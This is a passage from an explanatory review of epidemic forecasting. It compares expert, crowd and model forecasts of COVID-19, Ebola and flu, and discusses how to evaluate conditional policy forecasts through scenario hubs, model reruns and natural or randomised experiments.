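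The experts tended to expect small outbreaks that did not occur. In January 2020, all but one gave a probability of at least 90% to two or more cases in the zone of Mandima, which reported none. Each of those forecasts scored at least 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%. The same experts gave no chance to 20 or more cases in Beni, which reported 22. Twelve of the 15 overestimated the number of zones that would reach two cases and underestimated the number that would reach 20. Their caution is understandable because their job is to stop outbreaks, but anyone who uses their probabilities in a forecast needs to correct for it.

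Experts did better at predicting Ebola cases in new places. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real-time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports forecasts for zones that each expert could nominate from outside the main list. For December, two of the ten experts named both Butembo and Katwa, which turned out to be the only unlisted zones with more than two cases. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than the models' forecasts in every month, and adding the models made it less accurate.

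However, this comparison favoured the experts, because the researchers gave a probability of zero to every zone that an expert didn't name. No unlisted zone reached two cases in February or March, so an expert who named no zones would have had a perfect score. The main comparison favoured the models, because some experts gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to its first day.

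In the Pennsylvania flu exercise described earlier, Hoyt and colleagues asked officials for their reasons as well as their predictions, and collected 102 explanations for the predicted peak in hospitalisations. Besides past seasons, officials mentioned factors that the model had no information on: a poor match between the vaccine and the circulating strains, falling vaccination rates, and the tendency of flu to be milder when COVID-19 is widespread.

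Hoyt and colleagues had no comparison group of non-experts, so the exercise can't show how much professional experience helped. The experts' written reasons may be more useful to a modeller than their numbers, because a judgement about the vaccine can go into the model as a prior on the number of susceptible people.

### Averaging people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, their average should be more accurate than either alone. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues tested this in *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), using six monthly surveys in the United States from January to June 2021. They combined forecasts from 46 computational models with forecasts from members of two forecasting websites, 68 from Metaculus and 323 from Good Judgment Open. The 12 outcomes were national cases and deaths in one week of each month.

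Individual people were less accurate than individual models on average, but an ensemble of people did about as well as an ensemble of models. Combining the two improved the forecasts of cases. For deaths, the combination was usually about as good as the models alone or slightly worse. The results for Germany and Poland differed between cases and deaths in the same way.

Missing forecasts made it hard to combine human and model predictions. The average person skipped 71% of the 12 forecasts, and the average model was missing 34%, so the researchers tried several ways of filling the gaps. The best method lowered the average WIS for cases by about 8,600, but its success was probably partly luck, because they tried so many methods on only six outcomes of each kind. A simpler version, which gave equal weights to only those forecasters who had answered everything, lowered the score by about 2,800.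 The researchers regard this result as some of their best evidence. McAndrew and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses. They also note that cases and deaths were falling for most of the period, so it provides little evidence about epidemics that are growing or about to peak.

In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd's forecasts to the model ensemble improved predictions of cases at every horizon but mostly worsened predictions of deaths. In the Ebola study, adding the models' forecasts to the experts' improved accuracy at the two-case threshold for the main list of zones but reduced it for the nominated zones. A forecaster therefore can't assume that averaging two sources will beat the better one alone, and has to know beforehand which is stronger for the outcome in question.

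McAndrew and colleagues suggest asking people to forecast only cases, then using a model to predict deaths from those forecasts. Researchers had already tried a similar approach in a UK experiment, and the forecasts of deaths were poor.

### Turning people's R_t into cases and deaths

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a public tournament from 24 May to 16 August 2021, while the government was lifting its last restrictions and the Delta variant was spreading. The 90 participants, 21 of whom described themselves as experts, could forecast cases and deaths directly, predict R_t instead, or do both. Predicting R_t lets people concentrate on how policy and behaviour will change transmission and leaves the delays to a computer. The method had five steps:

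1. A model estimated R_t from past case reports. The application showed this estimate to the participant, with R_t staying level on average in the future.
2. The participant adjusted the median and width of R_t for six weeks: the previous two, for which reports were still incomplete, and the next four.
3. The software drew 1,000 values from each week's distribution, sorted them, and joined values of the same rank into 1,000 paths for R_t.
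4. The renewal equation converted each path into infections. The software then added the delays from infection to report, a weekday pattern and random variation to produce reported cases.
5. A second model spread those cases over the delay from report to death and multiplied them by the case fatality ratio, the share of reported cases that end in death.

The third step makes the strong assumption that a path that is high in the first week is high in every week, so a participant can't express the belief that R_t will rise and then fall back. Suppose each week's ln R_t has a standard deviation of 0.1 and one generation of infection takes a week. After four weeks, the log of infections has a standard deviation of 0.4 if the errors all go the same way, as this step assumes, but only 0.2 if they are independent. Bosse and colleagues think building the paths this way probably made the forecasts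 worse.

The table shows scores for forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to the European Forecast Hub's ensemble, which included a median of about ten models. Scores on the log scale compare the logarithms of the forecasts and the counts, while scores on the natural scale compare the forecasts and counts directly.

| | Cases, log scale | Cases, natural scale | Deaths, log scale | Deaths, natural scale |
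|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Forecasts through R_t | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Both kinds combined | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

For cases, which forecasts are more accurate depends on the scale used to measure error. In an invented example, there are 20,000 cases in a week of growth and 100,000 at the peak. Forecaster A predicts 20,000 and 200,000, and forecaster B predicts 10,000 and 130,000. On the natural scale, A's average error is 50,000 and B's is 20,000, so B is more accurate. On the log scale, predicting half the true number counts as much as predicting double, whatever the number's size. A's average error is then 0.35 and B's is 0.48, so A is more accurate.

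The R_t forecasts resembled A's. They were higher than the ensemble's, especially around the July peak, so they scored badly on the natural scale. The ensemble's lower forecasts missed more of the rise in June, which hurt its score more on the log scale. A hospital manager worried about running out of beds should probably care most about large absolute errors, while an official who needs early warning of growth has more reason to use the log scale. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, and Bosse and colleagues had at least announced in advance that they would award the prizes on the log scale.

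The gain on cases is also small. The average log score was 0.23 for the R_t forecasts and 0.25 for the ensemble. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2 over only 13 weeks. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble beat all the human forecasts of cases on both scales.

### Why did the R_t method fail on deaths?

For deaths, the R_t forecasts scored about twice as badly as the ensemble on both scales. Their 90% intervals contained the true number only 46% of the time, compared with 85% for the direct forecasts. Most participants who used both methods did worse when forecasting through R_t than when forecasting directly, so ignorance about deaths can't fully explain the poor scores.

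One likely cause is the case fatality ratio, which the software estimated from the previous four weeks and held fixed for the next four. In the summer of 2021 the true ratio was probably changing quickly, because vaccination and immunity were spreading, Delta was replacing an older variant, and the European football championship had shifted infections towards younger people. If the ratio falls from 0.4% to 0.2% but the software still uses 0.4%, it will forecast 800 deaths from 200,000 cases when 400 people will die, even if the participant's R_t is exactly right. The R_t forecasts did overpredict deaths in June and July, but they underpredicted them in August.

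Participants also had no way to notice the error. The application showed them the cases that their R_t implied, but the researchers had run out of time to add the same preview for deaths. A preview alone might not have solved the problem, because participants could not change the fatality ratio. Someone who saw a forecast of too many deaths could have reduced it only by lowering R_t, which would have made a good forecast of cases worse.

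The experiment can't separate the effect of the fixed ratio from that of the missing preview. Bosse and colleagues suggest feeding people's direct forecasts of cases into the death model, which would show how much of the error arises in that last step. Until someone does this, the failure is stronger evidence against this pipeline than against asking people for R_t. More generally, a model that accepts expert judgement on one quantity may discard the experts' knowledge of another.

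The good result for cases also needs some caution. Participants could preview the case curve, so some may have adjusted R_t until the curve looked right, which amounts to forecasting cases directly. The software also estimated past R_t from reported cases, so a change in testing could have biased both the model's forecasts and those of participants who started from its estimate.

### Fitting one model to both

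None of the studies so far tests a joint Bayesian model, in which data and judgement together determine the unknowns. The American surveys pooled experts' answers. The German and Polish study, the Ebola study and the 2021 ensembles compared people's forecasts with models' forecasts and then averaged them, while the Pennsylvania exercise only compared them. The British method passed information only from people to a model.

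The closest test used data from the 2023/24 flu season in the United States. McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, fitted a compartmental model to weekly hospital admissions in every state, then fitted it again to the admissions plus 696 Metaculus forecasts of when admissions would peak and how high. Treating forecasts as data is similar to the noisy-observation approach described above. An earlier experiment, *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024), showed 3,000 people simulated hospital data and asked for their predictions.

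The combined model predicted weekly admissions more accurately than the model without human forecasts at horizons of more than four weeks, but less accurately at one to four weeks near the peak. Both effects occur because admissions early in a season show how fast flu is growing but not how many people it can still infect.

A human forecast of the peak helps to choose between versions of a model that fit current data equally well. Suppose two versions fit this month's admissions equally well and have an R_t of 1.5, but one has a million susceptible people and the other has four million. For some weeks they predict nearly the same admissions. By the end of the season, about 58% of the susceptible people in each version will have caught flu. If 1% of those infected need hospital care, the first version predicts about 5,800 admissions and the second about 23,300. In the study, adding the human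 forecast lowered the estimated number of susceptible people, which stopped the model from predicting runaway growth. But the combined model also missed growth that really was explosive, as in Texas in December.

Combining human forecasts with the model also corrected errors in the human forecasts of the peak's height. Four weeks after the peak, these were far less accurate than forecasts from the model alone, which used data showing that admissions had fallen. The combined model was about as accurate as the model alone. However, the human forecasts alone predicted the timing of the peak better than the combined model did, both at the peak and four weeks later.

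McAndrew and colleagues gave the surveillance data and the human forecasts equal weight, and they suggest giving the data more weight for short horizons and people more for long ones. That might improve the scores, but a correct posterior should give the best forecast at every horizon without reweighting. If reweighting does help, that would suggest that the model's structure is wrong or that it misstates how reliable the human forecasts are. The researchers also treated the timing and height of the peak as independent, though they are probably related.

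Another way to test the value of the human forecasts would be to give the comparison model a prior based on peaks in past seasons. Such a prior might also have prevented the runaway forecasts, without human input. The study also covers only one season, and its results from 50 states are far from 50 independent tests, because flu tends to rise and fall in many states at about the same time.

People can't forecast every state every week, so the Metaculus forecasters covered only ten, and another model extended their forecasts to the other 40. The extended forecasts of the peak's timing were about as good as the originals, but those of its height were worse. A panel that forecasts a few well-chosen regions may therefore be enough for some purposes.

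### Small crowds and borrowed models

The crowds in these studies were small and kept changing. A typical forecast in the German and Polish study came from six people, and a typical week of the British tournament had 17 participants. In both, the median participant submitted only once. The only two people who forecast every week in Germany and Poland were study authors, and authors made 22% of the human forecasts in Britain. The results may therefore reflect the judgement of a few committed modellers more than that of a crowd.

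The evidence also doesn't settle whether expertise helps. In the British tournament, self-described experts as a group predicted cases two weeks ahead more accurately than non-experts did. Their forecasts of deaths scored worse than the non-experts' on the log scale but better on the natural scale. Combining the two groups gave a better score than either group alone in all four comparisons, which supports using a broad panel rather than only experts.

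Expert judgement is also hard to separate from models. The forecasters could consult any model they liked. In the American surveys, the median expert attributed 75% of each prediction to models and experience and the rest to intuition. Some of the Ebola experts may have seen the competing models' results, which were on a public dashboard. In Britain, the crowd's forecast was part of the ensemble it was compared with, which would tend to make the two look more alike. The models also depend on their builders' judgement.

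When human forecasters borrow from models or data, it matters less for comparing their forecasts with a model's than for combining the two in a joint model. A decision maker may not care whether an accurate forecast came from intuition or from somebody else's software, but a joint model can count the borrowed information twice. Some double counting is likely with the flu forecasts on Metaculus, because the forecasters could see past admissions. None of these studies estimates how much of the information in the human forecasts was new.

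Except for some questions about state policies in the American surveys, the COVID-19 studies scored unconditional forecasts, which include people's guesses about what governments will do. Bosse and colleagues warn that such forecasts may be a poor basis for policy, and that getting people to set aside their expectations may be harder than fixing an assumption in a model. Good scores on these forecasts are therefore only weak evidence of skill at predicting what a chosen policy would do.

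## How can a forecast be checked when only one policy is tried?

A forecaster who predicts deaths both with and without a lockdown can be scored on only one of the two predictions, because the country either locks down or doesn't. Even that prediction can be hard to score, because governments rarely do exactly what the forecaster described. If the lockdown starts a week late or leaves factories open, an evaluator has to decide whether the forecast's condition was met.

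An accurate forecast for the adopted policy also doesn't show that the forecaster was right about the policy's effect. In the example at the start, the forecaster expected 10,000 deaths with a lockdown and 60,000 without. If the government locks down and 10,000 people die, the first number was right. But deaths without a lockdown might have been 60,000 or 12,000, and the case for the lockdown depends on that number.

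### Reopening in three American states

Conditional questions about real decisions are rare, but McAndrew and Reich asked their panel of infectious disease modellers three in the spring of 2020. For each, the modellers predicted a state's average daily reported cases a few weeks later, once assuming that the state loosened its restrictions and once assuming that it didn't. The table shows the pooled predictions and the errors that McAndrew and Reich calculated for the medians.

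| State and period | Policy assumed | Median | 80% interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 10–16 May | Restrictions loosened | 1,044 | 580 to 2,292 | 75% |
| Georgia, 10–16 May | Not loosened | 487 | 273 to 1,156 | 18% |
| Texas, week ending 13 June | Restrictions loosened | 1,358 | 734 to 2,732 | 23% |
| Texas, week ending 13 June | Not loosened | 825 | 231 to 1,608 | 54% |
| Washington, week ending 7 June | Accelerated restart in all counties | 554 | 263 to 1,053 | 76% |
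| Washington, week ending 7 June | No accelerated restart | 332 | 158 to 644 | 5% |

The errors imply that the states reported about 595, 1,775 and 315 cases a day. McAndrew and Reich judged that Texas had loosened its restrictions and that Georgia and Washington had mostly not done what the reopening scenario described. If they were right, the forecast for the policy each state adopted was the more accurate one in all three.

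The choice for Georgia is hard to defend. McAndrew and Reich based it on the state's decision of 30 April to extend its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk. But *Governor Kemp's Executive Order 04.20.20.01* (Georgia Governor's Office, 2020) allowed gyms, barbers and nail salons to open from 24 April, and restaurants and theatres from 27 April, the day the survey began. According to a statement from the Georgia Governor's Office (2020), the shelter order expired for most residents on the night of 30 April and continued only for elderly and medically fragile people. The Associated Press described the reopening as among the most aggressive in the country (*Georgia shelter-in-place order to expire at midnight, governor says*, 2020).

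Georgia did not return to normal, since bars and nightclubs stayed closed and businesses had to enforce distancing. But its policy was still much closer to "loosened" than to "not loosened", so the "loosened" forecast is the one to check. Its error was 75%, compared with 18% for the "not loosened" forecast, and the real figure of about 595 was barely inside its interval, which started at 580.

This doesn't prove that the experts exaggerated the danger of reopening. If reports in Georgia lagged infections by about 11 days, as in Germany, the cases reported on 10–16 May came from infections between about 29 April and 5 May. Restaurants had been open for only a few days by then, and the governor was still urging people to stay at home. The experts may have predicted the eventual effect correctly but expected it too soon, or they may have started from too high an estimate of current infections.

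The "loosened" label fits Texas, but it was unclear what not loosening would have meant. McAndrew and Reich give 18 May as the date when the state decided to reopen retail businesses. The Texas Tribune (2020) had reported that shops, restaurants and cinemas could open at 25% of capacity from 1 May, and that a second phase at 50% could start on 18 May at the earliest. Experts surveyed on 4 May, who had to imagine that Texas "did not loosen restrictions", could have pictured either a halt at 25% or a return to full closure, so the pooled forecast may have averaged answers to two different questions.

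Washington's policy fell between its two scenarios, because on 22 May the state decided to reopen 25 of its 39 counties. It is reasonable to treat this as "no accelerated restart" because the other scenario required every county to reopen by 16 May. The partial reopening also came too late to have much effect on the cases reported in the first week of June, which, with an 11-day delay from infection to reporting, came from infections around 21–27 May.

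The intervals make the choice of scenario matter less than it seems, but they also make the test weak. In Georgia and Washington, the intervals for both policies contained the outcome. In Texas, cases exceeded the upper limit of 1,608 for "not loosened", the only interval that missed the outcome. Even if the 80% intervals were perfectly calibrated and the three questions were independent, all three intervals for the adopted policies would contain the outcome only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), so three questions are too few to confirm or refute the panel's calibration.

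The intervals can overlap even if the experts were sure that reopening would raise cases. An expert might be certain that it would double them but have little idea of the starting level, which would widen both intervals. A better survey would also ask for the ratio between the two outcomes. The medians for Georgia imply a ratio of 2.1, but two separate intervals don't show how uncertain the experts were about that ratio.

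A rule written before the survey would have prevented most of the argument over labels. For example, restrictions could count as loosened if restaurants may serve customers indoors by 1 May. Someone who hasn't seen the case counts should apply the rule, since an evaluator who knows the outcome may favour the scenario that fits it. Partial reopenings are common enough to justify a separate scenario.

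### What the scenario hub could check

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub produced far more conditional predictions than the expert surveys. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 rounds of the hub's projections, released between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round used four to nine models. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread. The hub combined the models' projections in a linear pool that left out the most extreme values.

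The researchers first checked whether reality fell between the two levels of each factor. It did for 14 of the 19 factors that they could compare with data. They then selected the projections to score:

1. They dropped all the weeks after an unanticipated variant had passed 50% prevalence nationally, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. They compared the scenarios with later data on vaccination and published estimates of the variants' properties, and kept the closest scenario.
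3. If the data could not separate two scenarios, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

These steps left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. In that set, the pool's 95% intervals contained 79% of the observed values for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The intervals were too narrow, but much less so than those of a typical single model, which contained only 40% to 42% of the observed values.

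Howerton and colleagues also compared the pool with a naive model, which assumes that the current level will continue. On average, the pool's weighted interval score was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for admissions and 58% lower for deaths. Results varied widely between rounds, and in the worst round for cases the pool's score was 3.3 times the naive model's. Forecasts issued four weeks before each date scored better than the pool on all three outcomes, as expected, because for most of the period they used much newer data.

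Beating a naive model is good evidence that the pool could project an epidemic several months ahead when its assumptions held, but weaker evidence that it captured the effect of any one assumption. If the models represented the effects of vaccination and new variants correctly, the scenario closest to reality should also have had the best score. It did in 57% of the combinations of round and outcome. One of the four scenarios counted as closest in half of the rounds, and two did in the other half, so random ordering would have put a closest scenario first roughly 38% of the time. In the remaining 43% of combinations, a scenario with less accurate assumptions scored at least as well, presumably because errors in the model offset errors in the scenario.

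Another limit is that scenarios can leave out factors that matter. In the summer of 2021, one round's projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though its scenarios bracketed both the real vaccine coverage and the variant's transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines waned faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour during the lull in early summer, and the scenarios varied neither factor.

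Howerton and colleagues could not check the scenarios about restrictions, which is the most important limitation for anyone forecasting lockdowns or closures. Several early rounds included assumptions about such measures and how well people would comply. Data on policies and mobility existed, but the researchers found none that matched the scenarios closely enough, so they treated all the assumptions about restrictions as equally realistic. No health agency counts compliance the way it counts vaccine doses. The hub's record therefore supports its projections for vaccination and new variants much more than those for restrictions.

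### A later round and an effect too small to see

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares a later round of projections with what happened between April 2024 and April 2025. Nine teams had projected the year under three vaccine recommendations (for nobody, for people at high risk or for everyone) and two rates at which the virus might evolve to escape existing immunity. The United States recommended vaccination for everyone, so the evaluators knew which policy had been adopted.

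The pool's 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of the observed values, but all the scenarios put the main peak in December or January. The largest wave peaked in August, and the winter wave was smaller. Loo and colleagues think this error came partly from assuming that the virus would escape immunity at a roughly constant rate. The variant that emerged in summer escaped immunity more than the winter variant did. The researchers could hardly check the summer projections of hospital admissions, because under 75% of hospitals sent data to the national system between May and November 2024.

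The good result for deaths barely tests the vaccine's effect. With faster immune escape, the projection was 54,000 deaths if the vaccine was recommended for everyone (95% interval 17,000 to 98,000) and 62,000 with no recommendation (18,000 to 115,000). The researchers estimated that recommending it for everyone would prevent about 9,000 deaths. If the vaccine had prevented none of these, the toll would have been about 9,000 higher than projected, which would probably still have been within the 95% interval because that interval is 81,000 wide.

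Loo and colleagues say their projections are useful for comparing the scenarios, not for forecasting the year. The difference between two scenarios can be more reliable than either projection, because many errors affect both equally. But the comparison needs its own evidence, such as studies of how well the vaccine protects individuals.

The differences projected in the hub's next round can't be observed directly either, because the country could follow at most one of the vaccination policies being compared. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) projects that vaccinating only high-risk people from mid-August 2025 would prevent 90,000 hospital admissions compared with no vaccination. Including everyone would prevent another 26,000, and starting in late June would prevent another 15,000 (95% interval −3,000 to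 33,000).

### Rerunning the model with what happened

When a conditional forecast misses, the assumptions may have been wrong, the model may have been wrong, or both. Rerunning the model with the conditions that occurred helps to separate the two. Let m(x) be the model's projection under conditions x, and y the observed outcome. Then

m(assumed) − y = [m(assumed) − m(actual)] + [m(actual) − y]

The first bracket is the model's estimate of how much of the forecast error comes from the assumed conditions. The second is the model's error under the real conditions.

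Suppose a forecaster assumes that a measure will halve contacts and projects 1,000 hospital admissions. Contacts fall by only 35%, and hospitals admit 1,800 people. The forecaster then reruns the model with the 35% fall, and it projects 1,500 admissions. The original forecast was 800 admissions too low, with 500 of the error due to the assumption about contacts and 300 due to the rest of the model.

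A rerun can also show that a forecast was right by luck. If hospitals had admitted exactly 1,000 people, the original projection would have matched the outcome. But the rerun under the real conditions would still give 1,500, which is 500 too high. An over-optimistic assumption about contacts would have hidden the model's error.

The rerun has to use the model's code, priors and data from the day of the forecast, and replace only the assumed conditions with those that occurred. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, warn that modellers have since learned more about the epidemic and have a reason to look good. They suggest building a fast approximation to each model in advance, which could later supply the model's projection for any conditions. The new inputs must also come from independent measurements. If a modeller estimates R_t from the later case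 counts and feeds it back into the model, the model will reproduce those counts almost automatically, so the match doesn't test the forecast.

Which conditions to replace depends partly on who will use the forecast. In the example, the transmission model was off by 300, but the minister who asked what the measure would do received an answer that was off by 800. Predicting compliance was part of the forecaster's job, so replacing the assumed compliance should be used to show which part of the forecast needs repair, not to improve its score. Howerton and Lessler recommend settling such questions when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can later choose whichever treatment makes the forecast look better.

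Experts can't redo their forecasts in this way, because they can't forget what happened. In June, for example, the Georgia panel could not have reliably said what it would have predicted earlier for open restaurants and closed bars. A facilitator can prepare for this by asking beforehand for forecasts under several degrees of reopening, or for separate estimates of compliance and the effect of full compliance. In the second case, the modeller can later replace the compliance estimate with survey data and keep the rest of the expert's judgement.

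Even an honest rerun tests the model only under the conditions that occurred. Suppose a second model also gives 1,500 admissions when contacts fall by 35%, but gives 1,300 instead of 1,000 when they fall by half. The rerun assigns both models the same error of 300, although one predicts that the stricter measure would prevent 500 more admissions and the other only 200. Howerton and Lessler therefore define the error that matters as

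m(x_i) − t(x_i)

where x_i is the scenario that the decision maker considered and t(x_i) is the true outcome if it had occurred. Nobody observes t(x_i), so an evaluator has to estimate the error from somewhere else.

### Simulated epidemics

A simulation can run the same epidemic twice, once under each policy. Howerton and Lessler used this to test ways of estimating the unobserved error. They simulated epidemics in 50 places, with vaccine coverage ranging from 30% to 50% and a different R_0 in each. Ten models with slightly wrong parameters projected total infections at 30% and 50% coverage. The researchers could also run the true model at those levels, so they knew every model's real error.

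Scoring only the closest scenario, which is essentially what the hub's evaluators did, gave biased results. The places closest to the 30% scenario had coverage between 30% and 40%, more than the scenario assumed, so their epidemics were smaller and even a perfect projection looked too high. The places closest to the 50% scenario had less coverage than it assumed, so a perfect projection looked too low.

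Two methods that used the variation between places did better. In one, the evaluator reruns each model at every place's actual coverage, fits a curve to the errors against coverage, and uses it to estimate the error at 30% and 50%. The estimated errors were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones in 14 of 20 tests. In the other, the evaluator fits a curve to the observed epidemics, uses it to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%, and compares the projections with those estimates. This succeeded in 10 of 20 tests and worked well only when the evaluator also knew each place's R_0.

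Howerton and Lessler still prefer the second method in most cases, because it can use established techniques for estimating causes and doesn't require a rerun. Any error in the estimated outcomes also affects all the models equally, so comparisons between them are fairer. The first method is better when a simple curve can't capture an effect such as herd immunity. They advise using both if possible.

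The simulation's conditions were favourable because the data had no errors, the models had nearly the right structure, and coverage was unrelated to how severe each place's epidemic was. Real governments impose stricter measures on worse outbreaks, which would bias both curves. A simulation can therefore show that a method fails, as this one did for scoring the closest scenario, but success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

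Experts could take the same kind of test. A researcher could show them data from a simulated outbreak, ask for forecasts under two policies and then simulate both policies. This would show whether they confuse the effect of a policy with what a government's choice of it suggests about the outbreak, or forget that a policy takes time to affect deaths. But the programmer decides how the simulated people react to a lockdown, so the test can't measure how well experts understand real people's reactions.

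### Regions that act at different times

When one region adopts a measure before another, the later region shows roughly what would have happened without it. Suppose region A closes its schools on 1 March and region B on 15 March. In the first half of March, R_t falls from 1.4 to 1.0 in A and from 1.3 to 1.2 in B. If R_t in A would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as in B, it would have reached

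1.4 × (1.2 / 1.3) = 1.29

The closures therefore cut R_t by about 23%, from 1.29 to 1.0. A forecaster who had predicted 1.0 with closures and 1.6 without would have been exactly right about the adopted policy, but the predicted cut of 38% would have been too large, and only a comparison with B would show this.

The result depends on the assumption that the two regions would have followed parallel paths if A had kept its schools open. The evaluator can check whether their paths were parallel before March, but a worse outbreak or more voluntary caution in A could still distort the comparison. People in B may also have become more careful when they saw A's schools close, which would make the closures look less effective. The comparison ends when B closes its schools too, so it can test the policy's effect in the first two weeks but not whether compliance fades in the third month.

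Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties, which created this kind of comparison within one state. A forecaster could have predicted cases separately for the counties that reopened and those that didn't. But if officials chose the counties with the fewest cases, a simple comparison would make reopening look safer than it was.

### Natural and randomised experiments

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the epidemic determines who gets a policy. School holidays are an example, since officials usually set the dates long before an outbreak. Schools therefore don't close first in the worst-hit places, which removes the main source of confounding. Warm weather and travel may still coincide with the holidays, as they may have in London in summer 2009, so comparing regions whose holidays start on different dates gives a better test. The evaluator learns the effect of a holiday, but an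 emergency closure in term time may work differently because parents are still at work.

Legal thresholds can serve the same purpose. Suppose restaurants must close in any district with more than 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people. Districts with 98 and 102 cases are nearly alike apart from the rule, so the closures probably caused any later difference between the two groups. The estimate applies to districts near the threshold and may not hold for one with 500 cases.

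In a randomised experiment, officials might draw lots to choose 20 of 40 districts to close their restaurants now, while the other 20 wait a month. Forecasters could record a prediction for each group before the draw and later compare both predictions with the outcomes. Each district would experience only one policy, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured.

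Precision is a problem because infection rises and falls together within a district, so the number of districts matters more than the number of people. Suppose the logarithm of hospital admissions varies between districts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 districts in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of

0.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.16

If the closures appear to cut admissions by 20% in an experiment with 40 districts, the 95% interval runs from a 41% cut to a 9% increase. With 160 districts, it would run from a 31% cut to a 7% cut. The 40-district experiment could refute a forecast of a two-thirds cut, but it could not distinguish a forecast of a 10% cut from one of a 30% cut.

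A lottery also tests a slightly different policy from the one a government would impose. Infected people cross district borders, so closures in one district also protect its neighbours. The measured difference between districts therefore understates the effect of closing restaurants everywhere. A public lottery also doesn't cause the alarm that a national order might, so a forecaster has to estimate that reaction separately when using the result to predict the order's effect.
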